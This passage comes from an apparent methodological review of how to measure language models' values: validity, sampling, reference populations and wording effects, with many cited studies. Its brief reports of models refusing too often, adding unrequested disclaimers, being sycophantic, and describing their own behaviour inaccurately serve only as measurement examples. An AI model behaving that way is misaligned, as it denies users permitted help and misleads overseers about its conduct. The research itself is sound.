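| Demographic | Answer as a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | Answer as a person with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Generated persona | Answer as a character the model has invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | Answer as a person who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

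The value anchor worked because it changed more than one score. For example, when the prompt described someone who protects the natural environment, the model rated that value highest, neighbouring values nearly as high and opposing values lower. Across runs with different anchors, the ratings reproduced the circular arrangement of values found in people. The models had evidently learned which values go together in people, but this is weak evidence about how they answer without an anchor.

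The poor results for the basic prompt may partly reflect a lack of variation, since a correlation across runs requires the runs to differ and these often barely did. In one model at temperature zero, some values had no variance, so Rozen and colleagues could not calculate the correlations. A missing circle may therefore mean only that 300 runs of one prompt vary less than 300 people would. In other cases, however, the models gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value, which is a problem for averaging those items. Rozen and colleagues concluded that the models could not be treated as individuals with coherent value priorities.

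Average scores alone would not have shown this. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A model can reproduce that order even if its answers to individual items don't correlate with each other as a person's do.

A better counterpart to a human sample is a set of different models, each treated as one respondent. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five value factors for models and compares them with Schwartz's values. Social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with benevolence, and rule-following at 0.62 with security. Rationality correlated below 0.5 with every Schwartz value. Human value categories therefore seem to fit models partly, and a researcher who uses them unchanged may miss differences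 between models that those categories don't cover.

### Whether stated values predict choices

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared questionnaire answers with choices in realistic scenarios. For the scenarios, they selected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions to express each of ten Schwartz values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options, each representing a different value. Ten models and 47 people from the United States answered the questions and a 40-item PVQ, with each person seeing a little over 100 scenarios.

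The researchers built two profiles of ten values for each respondent, one from the questionnaire and one from the share of choices that went to each value. The two correlated at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The models did understand the options. When the researchers told four of them to pick the action that best fitted a named value, they succeeded 88.7% of the time.

A correlation over ten values is imprecise. For a single profile, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.39 to 0.79 around a correlation of 0.32. Averaging over ten models would narrow the interval a lot if their errors were independent, but every pair of models had choice profiles that correlated at 0.99 to 1.00.

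This close match also raises doubts about the scenarios. The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' profile, even though individual people differed widely. Models and the average person may share priorities, or the actions written to express some values may simply be better advice. In one scenario, a separated father plans to introduce a three-year-old to his new partner without consulting the mother. The options include a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement and a reminder about family traditions. Models and people may choose the meeting because it is practical advice and the reminder is awkward, so their choice may be weak evidence of how much they value tradition.

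In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested behavior with a simpler choice. They had 21 models from 2023 and 2024 play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's stories. After a short conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar, the model answered the PVQ in character. In a separate task, it decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. The researchers varied the beggar's name, gender and fictional race, and checked whether characters who scored higher on a value also gave more.

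In the steadier models, characters with higher scores for benevolence and universalism gave more coins, as expected, and those with higher scores for power and achievement gave fewer. But the correlations were weak, and the one for benevolence stayed below 0.3 even in a version of Mixtral, the most stable model in the study. The experiment also concerns how consistently a model plays Gandalf or an orc, which is a different estimand from the values it expresses with no character assigned.

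In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the form of answer more directly. They studied 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. For every situation, the model rated prewritten responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any of them. A program assigned Schwartz values to the model's own answers. Each configuration also completed the 40-item PVQ.

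In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report almost no relation between the ordering of ten values in a questionnaire and their ordering in free text. The median within-model correlation across 14 models was 0.037. Each correlation compares a single model's two profiles, so the median shows that a typical model's questionnaire and free-text profiles disagreed.

Those two measurements differed in more than the form of answer. The situations were not matched to the PVQ portraits, and the program found no value in almost half of the written answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues compared answers to the same situations, the profiles were much more alike. Across 17 configurations, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. None of the configurations met the researchers' own requirement for the share of answers with a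 usable value score. The same program assigned values to both the prewritten responses and the free text, which may have made the profiles more similar.

A cleaner result does not depend on value labels. Among the ten configurations that passed all the researchers' checks on whether ratings predict choices, the median rate of choosing the higher-rated response was about 73%, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% by chance. Stated preferences therefore predict choices when both concern the same responses to the same situation.

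Even so, a model's answers to the same situation can differ completely between tasks. In a situation involving a divorce, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network, but a different response won every direct comparison. When the model wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan. Averaging the three results into one value profile would conceal that the answer depended on the task.

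### Political freedom in Sri Lanka

People also answer differently when a survey names a value than when it describes a situation involving that value. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a survey of Sri Lankan values in Sinhala, Tamil and English. In their pilot, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question used that term, but endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation in which it was at stake. The researchers concluded that respondents were unfamiliar with the term and had not rejected the value, and so wrote more scenario questions for abstract values.

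The pilot is reported without a sample size or percentages, and unfamiliarity is not the only possible explanation. A scenario may also win agreement because it contains a sympathetic character or an obvious injustice. Choosing between these explanations would require asking respondents how they understood each question.

The main survey, with 205 respondents, suggests that the problem affected more than one term. In it, 43% of respondents endorsed political freedom, 11% endorsed democracy and 8% endorsed opposition to corruption. Non-violence was endorsed by 91%, but peace by 32%. Muthugala and colleagues caution that the low figures reflect how they turned values into questions and do not directly measure importance. Their rule was to keep only values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. A benchmark that followed this rule would test models on non-violence but not on peace,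 which would carry the survey's specification error into the model evaluation.

A language model is probably familiar with the phrase "political freedom", at least in English. A more plausible error than unfamiliarity is that the model may readily endorse the phrase, which appears many times in approving contexts in its training data, but fail to apply the idea to a case that doesn't mention the phrase.

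### Unreliable measures and general questions

Weak correlations do not prove that stated values and behaviour are unrelated, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Classical test theory gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the researcher repeated the measurement. Kovač and colleagues report how consistently the characters kept their order when the conversation topic changed. The highest correlations were 0.43 for the questionnaire and 0.31 for donations. If these figures approximate reliability, even a perfect relation between values and donations would appear as a correlation of only about 0.37, and an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of about 0.68. The calculation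 is rough, partly because the researchers paired questionnaire and donation answers from the same topic, which may have raised the correlation between them. Still, their result is compatible with a fairly strong relation hidden by noise.

Noise is a less convincing explanation in Huang and colleagues' data. When the wording changed, the questionnaire scores varied by an average of 9.3% and the scenario choices by 2.5%. However, they averaged the questionnaire scores over five wordings with ten runs each, which should have removed much of that variation. Many other tests lack the reliability statistics needed for the calculation. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation and found these statistics for only three.

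The best evidence against blaming unreliability comes from a questionnaire written for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items on behaviors such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers, gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models, and derived five traits from the answers. The items for each trait agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency and usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93 or higher for every trait.

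Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were between −0.18 and 0.26, and only the correlation for verbosity rose substantially, from 0.40 to 0.71. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The sample of 25 models is small, and these traits are styles of response rather than values like equality, but the study shows that a questionnaire can be highly consistent and still fail to predict behaviour.

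Another explanation for weak links between answers and behaviour is that the questions are too general. Even in people, broad personality traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour, whereas stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with doing it. Kocielnik and colleagues compared general and specific questions in models. One item from a standard personality test asks whether the respondent is "someone who is cautious". Their specific version asks about the intention to flip cards carefully in a card game, which the model then plays.

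Specific items correlated with behaviour much more strongly than personality traits did. Within one conversation, the correlations were 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions) and 0.22 for risk-taking, while the best personality traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. The pooled correlation for the specific items was 0.40, or 0.25 with the implicit bias task included. Correlations ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so evidence from one model does not validate the items for another.

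Having both tasks in one conversation makes the test easier, because the model's earlier answers are still in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the relation between answers and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy but held for honesty and implicit bias. Better items can therefore strengthen some of the weak relations, but an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in new conversations has to test the prediction in separate conversations.

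### When self-description is the target

A researcher may want to measure only what a model says about its values. Users do ask chatbots what they believe, and a company or regulator might reasonably want to know how the chatbots answer. For that purpose, the model's statement that equality matters to it is the behaviour of interest, and the measurement would not be wrong just because it failed to predict the model's salary advice.

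This is a good defence of a narrow claim. According to Chetvergov and colleagues, a high rating is evidence that the model endorsed a response in isolation, but not that it will choose that response in a conflict. The defence fails when researchers measure ratings and then warn about the decisions a model will make in hiring or medicine.

A narrow estimand can also have specification error. Few users ask a chatbot to rate 40 portraits from 1 to 6. If the target is what a model tells users who ask about equality, the items should resemble those users' questions, and the model should reply in writing. Contreras's results suggest that the form matters even among self-descriptions. The ranking of the 25 models based on rated statements was unrelated to their ranking based on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

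### Checks a designer can run

Expert matching takes the least effort of the checks, and a designer can do it before running any model. Subject experts receive the unlabeled items and a list of constructs, including close rivals, and say which construct each item measures. For equality, the rivals might be kindness, fairness according to merit and obedience to the law. If experts often assign an equality item to kindness, the designer should rewrite or drop that item.

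Huang and colleagues ran a version of this check in which two experts tried to pick, from four actions, the one that expressed a given value. They were right 91.3% of the time in a sample of 50 questions, where guessing would have produced 25%. This is good evidence that the actions expressed the intended values, but it does not show that the four actions were equally sensible. If an evaluation pairs equality with a foolish alternative, it measures competence instead of values. A designer of forced choices should therefore also ask raters which option is the better advice, regardless of the values expressed.

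Measuring one construct with several methods can show when a score depends mainly on the format. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske explained the reasoning in 1959. Suppose a designer measures equality and security in 20 models, once with ratings and once with choices. If equality ratings correlate at 0.6 with equality choices and at 0.2 with security ratings, the construct appears to matter more than the format. If the two correlations are reversed, the ratings mostly reflect a general tendency to give high or low ratings, a response bias that reverse-worded items can help detect.

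Comparing value profiles requires a suitable baseline, since two profiles may look alike just because a model mentions kindness in nearly everything it writes. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared the similarity of profiles from the same situation with that of profiles from randomly paired situations. For ratings and free answers, the median advantage of the same-situation pairs was only 0.07 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, so most of the apparent agreement was general resemblance between profiles.

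An external criterion is the most demanding check, and it should match the estimand. For equal treatment, the criterion could be the advice a model gives in response to matched requests that differ only in the applicant's sex. Contreras's design can be adapted to other constructs. He wrote 20 ordinary requests that invited a behaviour without requiring it, sampled five replies to each from every model, and obtained human ratings and counts of words and disclaimers. Ratings by language models would have been cheaper but misleading for one trait, responsiveness, where the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings.

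The criterion also has errors, which the designer should estimate before interpreting a low correlation. In Contreras's study, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest observable correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation is also imprecise when there are few models. Even with 25, the interval for verbosity ran from −0.18 to 0.70. A designer with only five or six models cannot settle the question by correlating their average scores, but can test whether each model's ratings predict its choices across hundreds of matched situations. If the ratings do not predict the choices, the report should give the average rating of statements about equality without claiming that the model values equality.

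## Choosing questions, languages and reference populations: coverage and sampling error

Two researchers who agree on what equality means can still get different scores because they test different items. If both drew their items at random from the same list, the difference would be sampling error, and each could estimate it from the spread among their own items. Coverage error comes from what the list omits or duplicates, so researchers cannot detect it from the items they drew. For example, a thousand good questions about American workplaces do not measure how a model treats equality in an Indian family.

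A value evaluation needs coverage of situations and of the languages and contexts of use. If it compares the model with people, it also needs coverage of a human population. In a test of equality, the three might look like this:

| | Target set | List a researcher might use | What the list omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | Requests in which equal treatment conflicts with another goal | Questions from published surveys | Requests for advice or writing help |
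| Languages and contexts | Conversations in English, Hindi and Spanish | English items and their translations | Dilemmas particular to India or Mexico, and long conversations |
| Human population | Adults in the countries where the users live | An American survey panel | Everyone outside the United States |

### Items from surveys and items from real use

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Survey experts had already chosen the topics and worded the questions, and each poll came with answers from thousands of people. But OpinionQA covers only what Pew asked Americans in those polls. For example, it asks for opinions about guns but doesn't include requests for help with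 a speech about them.

Researchers can instead start from conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai during one week in February 2025. A Claude model classified each conversation as mostly factual or mostly subjective, and the researchers kept the 308,210 subjective ones (44%). Another Claude model then listed the values in each reply, counting any normative consideration that appeared to influence it. This produced 3,307 values, including "helpfulness" and "filial piety". Human reviewers who checked samples agreed with 94% of the subjectivity classifications and found that the values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

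The list describes one company's chat service in one week, and 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect privacy, the procedure dropped anything that appeared in only a few conversations, so very rare values are missing. Huang, Durmus and colleagues also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in the replies because its training emphasised helpfulness.

Even a perfect list of conversations would be hard to sample from, because most values rarely come up. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, while three-quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. A random draw of 1,000 conversations would contain many examples of helpfulness and most likely none of filial piety.

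Conflicts between values are also rare in ordinary requests. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests in English from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values far apart on Schwartz's circle. At that rate, a researcher would have to screen about 43,000 requests to find 100 such conflicts. The count is deliberately conservative, since it leaves out other kinds of request and conflicts that emerge later in a conversation. The resulting rate of 0.23% is far below the 44% of Claude conversations classified as subjective, largely because "subjective" includes questions such as how to design software. A claim that a test represents real use is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which situations count.

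*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this rarity by filtering a very large collection drawn from five public datasets, including WildChat. It examined which side models take when users ask for help writing about political issues.

| Step | What remained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect opening prompts | 1.77 million prompts | Later turns in the conversations |
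| Filter by language and keyword | 408,100 prompts | Other languages, and plainly irrelevant prompts such as coding requests |
| Classify relevance with GPT-4 | 32,100 prompts | Prompts unrelated to political issues |
| Group similar prompts, at least 15 to a cluster | 19,600 prompts in 396 clusters | Prompts that fitted no cluster |
| Review the clusters by hand | 212 issues | Spam, very toxic prompts, forecasts, and clusters based on a format |

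Röttger and colleagues intended most of these losses, but two could matter to someone who reuses the list. The clustering step dropped 39% of the relevant prompts, probably including many about less common issues. The review removed 39 clusters of very toxic prompts, including one of anti-LGBTQ sentiments, which a researcher studying tolerance would want to keep.

For the writing tasks, annotators took real requests and replaced the issue with a placeholder, as in "write a blog about [ISSUE]". They produced 5,362 templates, 3,916 of them distinct. Combining the distinct templates with the 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative framings gave 2,490,576 prompts. All eight models tested took the same stance in at least half of their responses on more than 70% of the neutrally framed issues.

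These prompts combine realistic parts in ways that may not be realistic. For example, the benchmark pairs a template asking for "a very bad and chaotic rap" with the Yugoslav Wars, a request that probably nobody has ever made. Removing duplicate templates also gave the rap the same weight as a much more common request for an essay, so an unweighted average does not describe typical use.

Public chat collections also have coverage errors. WildChat's users are anonymous and do not represent all ChatGPT users, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the collection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many automated prompts with identical templates in the later part of an expanded WildChat, so it used only conversations from before September 2024. Such prompts are like duplicate addresses on a survey's mailing list. Companies have better lists of conversations, but outsiders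 can rarely sample from them. In a pilot that Anthropic began in February 2026, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions written by outside researchers.

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 controversial American issues and found ten Reddit posts on each, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against. The 7,434 Americans who rated models' replies approved significantly less of replies to charged prompts than of replies to neutral ones, so a test that used only neutral prompts would have overestimated approval. However, Reddit users write for other people and may phrase things differently when talking to a chatbot.

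*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapts IssueBench to the Swedish election of September 2026. It replaces the original issues with 107 propositions, such as introducing an aviation tax, from three popular Swedish voter guides. Combining these with 77 writing templates and three framings produced 24,717 prompts per model. The propositions cover the issues the guides' editors chose for the election, which may differ from those Swedes ask chatbots about.

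Researchers also have language models write the items. For GYROval, Didenko and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 225 short scenarios. Each has two acceptable options, one of which is more secular or more favourable to personal freedom and equality. Three experts accepted 91 of the first candidates, which then served as examples for generating the rest. This method costs little and avoids questions that models may have memorised, but the later scenarios may resemble the first 91 more than they resemble users' problems.

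The mix of situations in a test can reverse its result. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore ranked the values that mattered in particular questions. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had an average weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153. In questions about personal life choices, the weights were 0.115 and 0.361. If a test mixed only these two topics, conformity would have the higher average weight only if more than 84% of the questions were about law, rights and social justice. Models' answers also depend on the situation. In GYROval, the average share of secular or pro-freedom choices was 57% when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour, although the models' ranking changed less.

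### Languages and contexts

OpinionQA and IssueBench are both in English, so neither can show whether a model expresses the same values in other languages. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared 309,815 subjective conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May. After adjusting for task, topic and the user's own values, the researchers found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

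Sampling equal numbers of conversations gave about 5,000 for each model in each language, enough to study the less common languages. But a plain average gives every language a weight of 5%, however many people use it. The value labels came from the 2025 list, condensed into 339 groups, so a value that appeared only in newer models' replies might have no label.

The language of a question can affect the answers more than the choice of model does. In a study of six models and five languages, Didenko and colleagues found that one model's answers often varied more across languages than different models' answers varied within the same language.

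Many languages are spoken in more than one country, so an evaluation must also choose which countries to pair with each language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) evaluated four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, chosen to cover widely spoken languages and countries with many survey respondents. English is paired with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, which helps separate the effect of language from that of country. French is paired only with Canada, so the results for French may not apply to France or Senegal.

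Most researchers add a language by translating English items. Didenko and colleagues translated all of GYROval into Russian, so that a model's English and Russian scores are based on the same scenarios. On average, the Russian versions had 89% as many words as the English ones, but one had only 31%, which suggests that its translation left out part of the scenario. Even a faithful translation keeps the situations chosen for the English version.

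Items written by native speakers can cover situations that translated items miss. Didenko and colleagues give the example of BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge for which native speakers in 16 countries prepared questions in 13 languages. A compromise is to let members of a community choose questions from a common pool. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, participants answered only the questions they considered important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. Singaporeans chose questions about religion more often than the four-community average, by about two percentage points.

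That selection rule is good for finding cultural differences but would exaggerate their average size, because it excludes questions on which participants expected the cultures to agree. Native-written items also make comparison harder, because a difference between two languages may come from the items. A sensible design uses a core set of translated items for comparisons and a set of native-written items for coverage, and reports the two scores separately.

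### The people in the comparison

A researcher who compares a model with people needs a reference distribution, the share of the population that gives each answer. Santurkar and colleagues calculated it for OpinionQA as

D(q) = Σ *w*(h) × F(h, q)

where F(h, q) records person *h*'s answer to question *q*, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The weight *w*(h) is that person's share of the total, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have degrees, compared with 40% of the population, and that 50% of graduates and 25% of the others say most people can be trusted. With equal weights, the share choosing trust is 40%. If each graduate instead receives a weight of 0.4/60 and everyone else 0.6/40, it falls to 35%.

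Santurkar and colleagues then scored each model's agreement with the reference from 0 to 1. For each question, they divided the 1-Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, then averaged these scores over all questions. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which are now long out of date. On most topics, the models' answers matched those of the American public about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change matched each other. The groups whose views the models reflected worst included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

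Survey weights correct for differences between the respondents and the target population, but they can't add people who had no chance of being selected. A low score on OpinionQA shows that a model differs from Americans, but not whether it is closer to Brazilians or unlike any population.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) used a broader source, the International Social Survey Programme, with 481,629 respondents from more than 30 countries. Coverage varies by topic. The family questions come from 39 countries in 2012 and the social inequality questions from 25 countries in 2019, so a difference in results between the two topics may partly reflect different countries and years.

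Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a subsample of 5,000 people, stratified by country, with 500 for each of ten topics. The family questions therefore had an average of 13 people per country. If half a country's population holds an opinion, an estimate from 13 people has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the subsample would be far too small as a reference for a single country's values. It was adequate for their purpose, which was to test how well models predict individual answers. Quadrupling it changed one model's average accuracy only from 34.21% to 34.32%.

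A broad sample within each country matters too. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* reports an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture on the Schwartz questionnaire, almost as large as the 0.354 between cultures. A reference sample of students could therefore be nearly as misleading as one from another country.

To compare models with Democrats and Republicans, Röttger and colleagues used votes from iSideWith.com, where volunteers answer questions on political issues. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 away from Republicans. The volunteers may be more partisan than other voters, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bruinsma and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary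 parties, which are few enough to include in full. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the models' differences in distance between parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Drawing the items

Many value evaluations use convenience samples, such as a well-known questionnaire, a dataset that is already online or the first fifty dilemmas that a model produces. This is reasonable for a pilot, but the standard error is calculated as if the items were a random sample from some population. With a convenience sample, it estimates how much the score would vary across similar items without showing which situations those items represent.

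Researchers can remedy this by writing down the item universe, the full set of items that could have been in the test, before selecting any. For equality, a researcher might specify three settings (work, school and family), two competing goals (efficiency and loyalty) and two tasks (giving advice and judging someone else's decision). That makes 12 kinds of item. Writing ten items of each kind and drawing four of each at random would give a test of 48 items from a universe of 120, and other researchers could see what the test leaves out.

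An existing list can also define the universe to sample from. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test whose scenarios trade off pairs of the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild*. A researcher who drew at random from the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs could generalise to the rest, but the list contains only values that Claude expressed during one week of 2025.

Stratified selection means drawing separately from each kind of item. Suppose a model gives the equal-treatment answer an average of 80% of the time on family questions and 50% of the time on work questions, and the standard deviation of these rates across questions is 25 points within each group. If the universe is half family and half work questions, 20 questions drawn at random from the whole give a standard error of 6.5 points, while ten from each group give 5.6 points. This gain in precision is modest.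 A more important benefit is that no kind of item can be left out by chance. Researchers can also oversample rare situations, such as the value conflicts in WildChat, if they give those items less weight when calculating an overall score.

Crossing the factors, so that every setting appears with every task, makes it possible to separate their effects. If all the family items asked for a judgement and all the work items asked for advice, a difference between family and work might come from the difference between judging and advising. GYROval crosses seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of its values, giving 224 combinations. Because it has essentially one scenario for each combination, its results can be averaged over themes or roles, but an unusual result for one combination could come from the combination itself or from the wording of its only scenario.

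### When repeated answers add little

Asking each item many times produces a lot of answers, but answers to the same item tend to be alike. Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people in one village, who resemble each other more than people from different villages do. Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

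Here *n* is the number of answers per item, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same item. The answers are independent if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, every repetition gives the same answer and the design effect equals *n*. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect.

For example, suppose a researcher asks 50 items 20 times each, half of the 1,000 answers favour equality, and ρ is 0.6. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 19 = 12.4, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of the square root of 12.4, to 5.6 points.

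GYROval is close to the extreme case. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times on each of the 225 scenarios at temperature zero, which gave 6,750 answers per model. The table shows how much information those answers provide at different values of ρ if half of them favour one side.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,750 | 0.6 |
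| 0.1 | 3.9 | 1,731 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 435 | 2.4 |
| 0.985 | 29.6 | 228 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 225 | 3.3 |

The median ρ across the models was 0.985. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would therefore understate the standard error by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30. At a higher temperature, repetitions usually differ more and so add more information.

Researchers can avoid the mistake without estimating ρ. They average the repeated answers to each item, calculate the standard deviation of these averages, and divide it by the square root of the number of items. With a stratified test, they do this within each stratum and combine the results using the stratum weights. Even a test with hundreds of items may be too small. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% probability typically takes about 1,000 items.

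Models can be duplicates too. Two of the 20 models in GYROval, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios that yielded usable results. The study therefore effectively covers 19 models, and counting the two separately would give one system double weight in any average over models.

The right unit of analysis depends on the conclusion. In IssueBench, a claim about how a model writes about carbon emissions generalises over writing requests, so the sample is the set of templates. Röttger and colleagues used a reduced version with 1,000 templates. Their comparison with voters covers only 20 political issues, and these are the sample for a claim that models favour Democrats. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20. If the issues were independent random draws and either party were equally likely to be closer, the models would be closer to Democrats on 17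 or more issues about once in 800 tries. But Röttger and colleagues used these issues because they matched questions on iSideWith, and they caution that the issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

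## Wording and presenting the questions: measurement error

After sampling the items for a test of equality, a researcher has to word each one and choose which answers to offer and in what order. These choices can cause measurement error in models as well as in people.

### How people answer, and what carries over to models

Survey methodologists often divide answering a question into four steps, following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls relevant facts and feelings (retrieval), forms an opinion from them (judgement) and fits that opinion to one of the answers on offer (reporting). Each step can introduce error. A person asked about trust might misread a double negative, think only of a recent burglary, settle for the first acceptable answer to save effort, or claim more trust than they feel to seem kind.

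Comprehension applies reasonably well to models, since a model's answer depends on what the question means. People also treat the form of a question as a clue to what the questioner wants. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may use wording, labels and option order in the same way when a question has no correct answer. Retrieval applies less well, because a model has no personal experiences, such as a burglary, to remember. However, earlier questions in the same conversation can influence its later answers, much as they do in an interview.

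Explanations of measurement error based on effort and fatigue mostly fail for language models. If each question has its own session, the 300th gets as much computation as the first, so answers do not become more careless towards the end of a questionnaire. Models differ from people even more in how they report an answer. A person decides on an answer and then looks for the matching box, whereas a model that has to reply with a letter produces the letter directly, and some letters may be more probable than others whatever they stand for.

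People and models can show the same response pattern for different reasons. People who read a list of answers tend to favour the early ones, while people who hear the list tend to favour the last, which is freshest in their memory. Models also favoured the last option in Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier's *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, but they received the whole list as text, so poor memory is an unlikely cause. Researchers can still use survey methodologists' tests and remedies, because these work by comparing versions of a question and do not require knowing the cause.

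### Wording

An early demonstration of wording effects used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed by only a few words, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 propositions, and Mistral's switched on 14.

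The final scores also changed. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis (further left) and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis (less libertarian). For each model, the scores from the two most distant wordings were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing evidence that models' political leanings keep the same direction across questionnaires. This is a fair defence of claims about direction, but it does not support comparing two models that received different wordings, since the two models' ranges on the social axis overlapped.

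Rupprecht and colleagues took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, altered each in ten ways, and put every version to nine models 25 times, which produced 167,400 answers. Their strictest measure was the share of questions for which an altered version gave exactly the same distribution of answers as the original. This share was often above half for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but averaged less than 5% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. For most models, paraphrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing five words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the answer options together changed them the most in eight of the nine models.

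An exact match is a strict standard for a model whose answers vary from run to run. If a model chooses trust 67% of the time, two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt will contain the same number of trusting answers only about one time in eight. The small models varied most when the prompt stayed the same, so some of their instability must be random variation.

Kamal and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets of value questions, including the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. For each item they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced its most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

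| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
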